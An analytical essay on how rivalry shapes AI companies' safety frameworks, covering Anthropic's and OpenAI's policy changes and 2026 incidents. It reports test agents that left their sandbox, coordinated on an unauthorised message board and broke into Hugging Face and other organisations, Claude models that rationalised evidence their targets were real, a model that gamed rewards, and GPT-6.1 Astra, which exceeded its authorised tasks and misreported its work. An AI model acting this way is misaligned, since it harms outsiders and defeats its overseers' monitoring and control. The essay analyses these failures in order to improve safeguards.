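Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns, which is more likely to turn up coincidences than a test planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that the odds of a player making an unsafe move were roughly twice as high if their rival had just made one. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

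The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When a player had just played unsafe and the rival had played safe, players who were ahead tended to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again. So the experiment provides some evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals, but not much that falling behind causes it.

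The experiment also cannot show how much of the pressure comes from rivals, because every player had a rival. The researchers would have needed a comparison group that played alone or for a much smaller prize. Unsafe moves paid more in every round regardless of who won, so some players might have chosen them even without a rival.

Unlike these players, companies have staff who can object, rivals they can talk to, and regulators. Their accidents can also hurt outsiders, whereas an unlucky player lost only a few pounds of their own winnings. Still, the game shows that people with no career or shareholders to worry about will often take a risk to get ahead, even when both players would do better by staying safe. Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build ever more powerful AI, but the paper openly reports the failed predictions.

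### How rivals entered the written rules

Developers have taken rivals into account in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published on the research blog of GovAI, an AI policy institute. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

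Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. In the first version, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, made the clause much easier to invoke. Anthropic could now reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

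In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

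OpenAI's clause applies only after something has happened, while Anthropic's could apply to something the company only expected. A company under pressure will find it easier to predict that a rival is about to do something dangerous than to prove that it has. But OpenAI's clause would let the least careful developer set the limit on how far others could lower their precautions, so if every developer adopted it, all of them could drop to just above that developer's level.

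### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and was a complete rewrite. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | Dropped; delays promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
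| Existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with weapons | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment for future models | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Plans for more dangerous models | Safeguards set out for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards set out for the next level only |
| AI that can do AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Lower threshold dropped; a case is recommended to all developers once AI doubles the pace of progress |
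| Internal oversight | Officer responsible for the policy, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations | Kept |
| Reports on overall risk | None | Added, every three to six months, covering some models that only staff can use |
| Roadmap of safety goals | None | Added, but not binding |

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do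 so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

That leaves out the case in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that case, although that is when a race would be most dangerous. It is also the most likely case, judging by Amodei's remark that companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also changed its starting position. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The starting position matters because Anthropic will often lack good evidence about its competitors. Under the new policy, that uncertainty favours going ahead, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch.

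Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, a change it described as minor. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic's policy page still listed that version as current on 2 December.

Other revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Since April, Anthropic's independent trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic replaced its promise to show completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It also clarified that the research threshold is crossed only if AI progress speeds up overall. If AI tools make research dramatically faster but other obstacles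 slow it down by as much, the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that progress would probably continue at the same pace in that case. The clarification still matters for competition, because both promises to delay apply only beyond that threshold.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone was that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. In its view, if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. OpenAI made the same argument for staying at the front of AI development in its 2018 Charter.

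Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The existing escape clause already covered a rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic rewrote its policy because of something it expected its competitors to do later. Anthropic said its main reason was competition, which is the warning sign that Barkett and colleagues proposed looking for.

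Anthropic also thought the old policy discouraged honesty. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a crossing could force it to introduce very expensive safeguards or even pause. Staff who judge a model might sincerely give the convenient answer when the evidence is unclear.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. But it added that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.

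The worry about honesty is reasonable, but there is more than one way to address it. If a rule punishes a company for reporting danger, one fix is to reduce the burden that follows a report, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone else decide whether the model is dangerous. Even a company with no competitors would have the same incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed, since the safeguards would be just as burdensome.

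Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with competitors. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, argued that nobody could yet meet the highest standards of security. A company that had promised to meet them would have to change that promise even if it had no competitors.

### Was the change for the better?

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy. They worried most that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public attention and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that admits the risk is too high but justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect.

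They also said that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was, and that some of them now trusted it less. They worried that other companies might weaken their own promises without adding any transparency in return. They thought Anthropic could easily have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, and they objected that it would still mostly judge its own progress. They argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

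But Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy closely. They thought it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks than to keep the promise and either pause or use the escape clause when the time came. Anthropic believed that it would lose its influence by pausing, and using the escape clause would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred honesty about the company's limits to commitments that it would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

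Their verdict depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, in which case little is lost by dropping the promise. But even a promise that a company might break gives staff something to point to when they ask for a delay, and executives have to explain themselves if they refuse. The new reports could serve a similar purpose. Anthropic published one, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August, as the policy required.

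### Have other companies done the same?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades nine developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

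Seven outside reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and all three were among the four companies that had not answered the survey.

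The grades reflect a particular group's views. The institute has long argued for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models, even though its customers can add the safety controls they need. The reviewers worked mainly from documents, so a company with good practices but poor paperwork could get a worse grade than it deserves.

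The finding about pauses is less open to this kind of objection, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. Rivalry could explain why all four companies retreated, but so could the growing capability of their models. Promises that had required nothing of the companies when the thresholds were far away were becoming burdensome, and each company might have retreated for that reason regardless of what the others did. The order and timing of the changes, and the reasons each company gave at the time, would be better evidence of rivalry than the fact that all four retreated.

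### When is "they would do it anyway" a good reason?

Safety frameworks now describe this kind of argument in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a company's model adds to the risk that other companies' models already create. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the argument as "you should see the other guy". Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve a risk report when this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

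Whether a precaution is worth taking when rivals skip it depends partly on how the harm would happen. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the least protected model that can do the job. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, filters on another company's model will prevent few attacks. The filters may still be worth having if that company's model is more capable or comes out months earlier.

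Accidents inside a company are different, because one company's carelessness still adds risk when another company is careless too. If two developers each have a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, the chance that at least one of them has an accident in a given year is 3.96%. If one developer buys the monitor, cutting its own chance to 0.5%, and the other does nothing, the chance of at least one accident falls to 2.49%. The monitor therefore removes 1.47 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the 1.5 points it would remove if there were no rival.

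A developer could reply that the monitor slows it down and would let a more careless company take the lead. The developer would need evidence that keeping the monitor would lose it the lead, that the rival would be more dangerous, and that it would use its own lead to make AI safer. Each claim is plausible for some precautions and some rivals, but a developer that never checks them is using its competitors as an excuse.

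A company's own speed also affects how fast its rivals go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's attempt to create a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few candidates have mentioned a practice, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but it suggests how competition could reward precautions.

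Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards both more powerful AI and better safety, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy works to some extent from behind, but less powerfully. They disagree about how much influence being in the lead adds and how much it speeds up the field, and nobody has measured either.

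A developer that would be careful if its rivals were should welcome a rule that binds them all, and should slow down when it is comfortably ahead. If it blames its rivals for its pace but opposes such rules, or speeds up when it has a lead, it probably has other reasons for hurrying.

The same test works inside a company. Suppose the manager who left some test runs unmonitored blames a rival's coming launch, and the rival then announces a month's delay. If the manager uses the month to monitor the remaining runs, the pressure did come from the rival. If the team adds features instead, or launches on the original date anyway, the pressure came from somewhere else.

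## What does the record at AI companies show?

The manager with the monitor is fictional, but people at real AI companies have made similar choices. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of some of these choices. Both companies had skipped some cheap precautions and taken some expensive ones, so cost alone can't explain what they did.

### A pledge of computing power and a shorter test

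In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to learning how to control AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led a new team to do this work. In May 2024, shortly after both had resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to getting that share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

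OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. That August he said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This category was broader than the original one and could include work on the safety of current products.

The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20, and its total doubles every year, those 20 units will be 2.5% of the total three years later.

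If the reports are right, the most natural explanation for the broken promise is that giving the team its chips would have left fewer for OpenAI's products. But the reports rely on former staff and anonymous sources, and outsiders can't check them without records of who used which chips.

The second dispute was about testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, after allowing months for earlier ones. Someone who had tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, said testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months in. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

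Both sides could be right. Software can run a test in an hour that would take a person a week, but it will mostly find the abilities that somebody thought to look for. Testing the same model both ways and comparing the results would show whether shorter testing is worse.

A month earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised the company's new statement on safety. He argued that it favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he read it correctly, anyone who wanted to delay a launch would have to prove it was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before the Challenger disaster, and would have less time to do so.

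### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent this. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What they did |
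|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
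| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that agents had seriously compromised it | They took it offline and rebuilt it with some of the holes closed |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Staff restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | The tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
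| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alarm | Staff stopped the tests, connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The alarm came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A tool detected suspicious activity, and the people who investigated found its source and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board. The precaution had worked as intended up to that point, but nobody then stopped the test.

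OpenAI had mainly monitored models' reasoning during large training runs and in its staff's coding agents, and it did not run the monitors on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

That estimate may be generous. OpenAI used what it learnt from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do better on this case than on one OpenAI hadn't anticipated. An alert also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

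### Why did nobody stop the tests?

The gap in monitoring is easy to explain by cost, since OpenAI prioritized the work it thought riskiest, much as the fictional manager did. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the controls on its test environment "balanced security and utility", so it knowingly accepted some risk to make the environment more useful. It also restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise, which looks hurried.

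But OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone rejected a precaution because of the resources it required. There is also little sign that a launch date caused the hurry, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had a better reason for leaving out some other safeguards. A hacking test is meant to show the most a model can do, and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil the result. This justifies switching off the filter, but not leaving out a monitor that only watches.

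Underestimating the models explains more. OpenAI thought the test environment was secure, and it describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. A low estimate of the danger also makes precautions look too expensive. Suppose the company with the $10 million monitor had estimated the yearly chance of an accident at 0.1% instead of 2%. If the monitor still removed three-quarters of the risk, it would prevent only $1.5 million of expected harm from a $2 billion accident, so the company would reject the monitor even if it had to pay for all the harm itself.

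This excuse weakens as the warnings accumulate. By 5 July, responders knew that agents could take over one of OpenAI's own services. Whoever restarted the tests must either have thought the repairs were enough or not have known all the facts.

There is direct evidence that the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents didn't know the whole story. One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, but in July the leaders still did not understand what was happening. OpenAI admits that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident. This is a much better example of structural secrecy than the resignations that Barkett and colleagues relied on, and it resembles NASA's unreported launch waivers.

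It may also have been unclear which team should handle the behaviour. OpenAI notes that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit neatly into either safety or security incidents. A security engineer might see a test behaving oddly, and a safety researcher might see a network problem.

The warnings may also have looked familiar. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to reduce. Staff who saw agents looking for shortcuts could have taken this for the usual problem, as NASA's engineers did when O-ring damage matched their predictions. That would be a form of drift, but this explanation is a guess without testimony from the people on call.

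Finally, people make mistakes. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes security executives who blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives who sell security have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's account partly supports them. Robert Costello, one of those interviewed, added that he would expect frontier developers to lead in designing systems that allow for human error. A mistake can explain why one layer of protection failed, but not why there was so little other protection in place.

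This evidence suggests that OpenAI protected and monitored the tests as it did mainly because it underestimated AI capabilities, and that the warnings changed so little mainly because of poor communication. Cost may have contributed to both, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

The evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those dates exclude the warning in May, the decision on 27 June and the discovery on 5 July. The outside researchers concentrated on what the models did. OpenAI was still reviewing its staff's response when it published its report.

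OpenAI also had legal reasons to word its account carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI's admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but the fact that it didn't mention cost is much weaker evidence that cost didn't matter.

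The on-call staff may look worse in hindsight than they were. Readers of the timeline know which alarm mattered, but to judge the staff fairly, they would also need to know how many similar alarms had proved harmless.

### Anthropic finds its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

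Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Neither company noticed until the review.

The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic generally used automated tools to check a sample of records after a test, and a sample can easily miss something so rare. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance.

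Once Anthropic decided to look at all the runs, though, it found the three incidents in about a day. The review used staff time and computing power, but a frontier developer could very likely have spared both in April. Other precautions would have taken even less. Either company could have checked the internet connection before the tests began, and the models' instructions could have specified which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks clear instructions would probably have kept the models off the internet.

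Financial cost, then, explains Anthropic's incidents poorly, and ordinary error explains them better. Each company may have assumed that the other had closed the connection. Anthropic had also underestimated the danger, and it points out that a test containing only fictional targets can seem to carry little risk.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Three companies had similar accidents within months, so one careless team is unlikely to be the explanation. All three may have seen testing as a way to prevent harm and overlooked the harm it could do.

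*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the attacks. Victims who don't know about an attack cannot sue or complain, so without its review Anthropic might never have borne any of the harm. A company that cared only about harm to itself would have had a good reason not to look, so the review is evidence of good intentions. But OpenAI's disclosure had made it likely that people would soon ask other developers the same questions.

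Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In August its staff noticed that the search had missed some records, and they found a fourth incident in them, from January. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, mainly because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. But after more careful study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away considerable evidence that their targets were real.

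Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims so early. The first explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models, even if its staff sincerely believed it. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR study records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. So METR's review could cover the human decisions, which the outside study of OpenAI's incident largely left out.

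### Which expensive precautions came first?

Both companies also gave up time and computing power for safety in 2026. If they did so only after an accident, they may have needed the accident to act on their good intentions. The table lists the main cases, including several from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| When in 2026 | Precaution | What prompted it | Did the company already know that its models had harmed outsiders? |
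|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its rewards | No |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Staff were producing tasks faster than they could check them | No |
| April to early summer | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and paused most new features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | No |
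| July and August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Yes |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Its own incidents | Yes |
| August | OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes, though Astra was not involved |
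| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | Yes, though GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved |

The first three cases show that a developer can slow down without a public accident forcing it to. In describing its freeze, Anthropic was also unusually direct about production pressure, writing that its staff were making training tasks "faster than our systems could vet them". During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's warning as a false alarm, which left flawed tasks in use too long.

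However, Anthropic itself stood to gain from these precautions. A model that learns to cheat during training is a worse product, and the theft of a frontier model would be very expensive for its owner. Anthropic admits that its security work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. An accident in those tests would mostly hurt other people, so we would expect a company that considered only its own interests to leave this gap. But Anthropic may also have overlooked the tests because nobody thought they were dangerous.

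### What did the summer pauses cost?

In February, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause training. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. But by the end of August, it had paused some of its training.

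Some pauses are evidently possible despite competition. But this was an easy case, because the two leading developers slowed down at roughly the same time, so neither could gain much on the other. If OpenAI had been three months ahead of a rival that kept going, a two-week pause would have used up about 15% of its lead.

The pauses were also partial. Anthropic kept most of its training going or resumed it by the end of August, while some high-risk tasks waited for human review or better monitoring. After its two-week pause, OpenAI continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 1 September it was still holding back some small experiments. A careful company would behave roughly this way, letting work resume as staff fixed particular problems rather than restarting everything on a fixed date.

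Self-interest could have produced much the same behaviour. OpenAI's agents had broken into its own systems too, and Axios reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) writes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A second accident could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and a lower share price. Nolan adds that the companies seemed to be competing to look careful about safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

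Some people who welcomed the pauses wanted future ones handled differently. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. She argued that the point is to have enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not to delay for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that measure, two weeks could be plenty or far too little, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the standard. Axios also reported that several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests in 2025.

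### The model that OpenAI did not release

The delay to Astra is somewhat better evidence of caution before harm. OpenAI pointed out at the time that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company slowed the release because of a test result, as its own framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the delay was short. Axios reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

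GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would otherwise have received it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

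OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found a problem, before the model had hurt any customers. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly in work without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Someone at OpenAI could easily have argued for releasing the model with a warning, or for fixing the problem after the launch.

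OpenAI probably gave up less by this decision than it seems, though. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, and two more models had followed a week before the cancellation, so customers already had something new to buy. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work would also be a poor product. Trout argues that markets encourage companies to prevent frequent harm to their own customers, which would lead to much the same decision.

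Withholding a model from customers does not remove the danger inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident came mainly from a model the company never intended to release, and so did one of Anthropic's incidents.

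The evidence therefore supports both readings of the companies' behaviour. Anthropic took expensive precautions before it knew of any accident, mostly against harm that it would have shared. Neither company adequately protected outsiders from its hacking tests until the tests had gone wrong. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may show that its standards now hold without a new accident, but it came only ten weeks after the company disclosed the last one. Rasmussen would have expected the accident's effect to fade, and after ten weeks it is too soon to tell whether the standards will outlast the shock.

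## Which arrangements inside a company keep precautions in place?

If the shock of an accident wears off, a company needs something else to keep its precautions in place in years without one. It can change who has to agree before work goes ahead, what happens when nobody decides, who controls the money for safety, and who can overrule whom. Most developers have made some of these changes on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose safety frameworks include accountability measures, but how well such measures hold up in the week before a launch depends on their details.

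### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, ten weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out detailed arrangements for reinforcement learning runs.

The guidelines center on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Staff write it before the activity goes ahead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies write safety cases too, and that governments consider using them to check whether companies comply with future rules.

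卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The team that wants to start or continue a run writes the safety case. It explains how the team will avoid teaching the model bad behaviour, contain the model, and catch misbehaviour as it happens.
2. Someone outside the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
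3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If staff discover something that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole, they follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
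6. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews.

The first step requires the team that wants the run to show that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden on the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that launching was dangerous and could not. A safety case can also slow drift, because the team writes down which precautions its argument relies on. If the monitor is one of them, nobody can switch it off without revisiting the argument.

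OpenAI already does something similar before it releases a model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff document why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. People who name such conditions in advance will find it harder to explain away bad news later.

A safety case can become a formality, though. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They did not resolve about 40% of the hazards they had listed, and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

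The dissent report is meant to prevent this. Because objecting is somebody's job, it carries less risk for that person's career, and nobody can assume a colleague has already done it. But objections may be less useful when the person making them is only playing a role. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups thought more originally when one member really disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. OpenAI could therefore ask someone who already doubts the run to write the report.

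How much protection extra vetoes add depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose three reviewers each have a veto, and each would stop a dangerous run half the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them will stop it 87.5% of the time. That figure could be little better than 50% if they all read the same briefing and worry about the same launch, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Extra vetoes also stop more safe runs. If three independent reviewers each wrongly stop 10% of safe runs, together they will stop 27% of them.

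Giving a role veto power can also change who gets it. An executive who dislikes delay can tolerate a strict critic as an adviser, but has a reason to choose someone more agreeable for a role with the power to stop a training run.

The automatic pause counters diffusion of responsibility, because work stops if everyone waits for someone else to act. It would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff responded to the alarm about the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop. The fifth step fits the events of early July better. Agents had just compromised an internal service, which should have undermined any argument that the test environment could contain them.

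However, the guidelines concern training runs, and the break-in happened during a test of finished abilities. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, traces the trouble to May, when models in training found a way to reach the internet. A safety case for that training should have failed then, but only if the people who saw the problem had told the reviewers.

### What is already in force?

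The September guidelines mix existing practice with plans. OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required" before a run continues, and said it was putting the recommendations into practice. But it also said it was still working on a framework, and it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

In November OpenAI described some controls as already in place. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers every stage from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the training controls in detail.

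| Arrangement at OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|
| Written justification of a model's risks before public release | In force under the framework of May 2026 |
| Training without an internet connection, with an automatic stop if a monitor detects one | In place by 18 November 2026 |
| Means of halting a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | In place by 18 November 2026 |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | OpenAI was introducing it in September |
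| Dissent reports, individual vetoes, safety in performance reviews | OpenAI was introducing them in September |
| Full safety case before every frontier reinforcement learning run | A goal in September, with the framework unfinished |

The first controls that OpenAI confirmed were ones that restrain models. Controls that restrain managers are harder for outsiders to confirm, because a veto leaves no public trace unless the company announces it.

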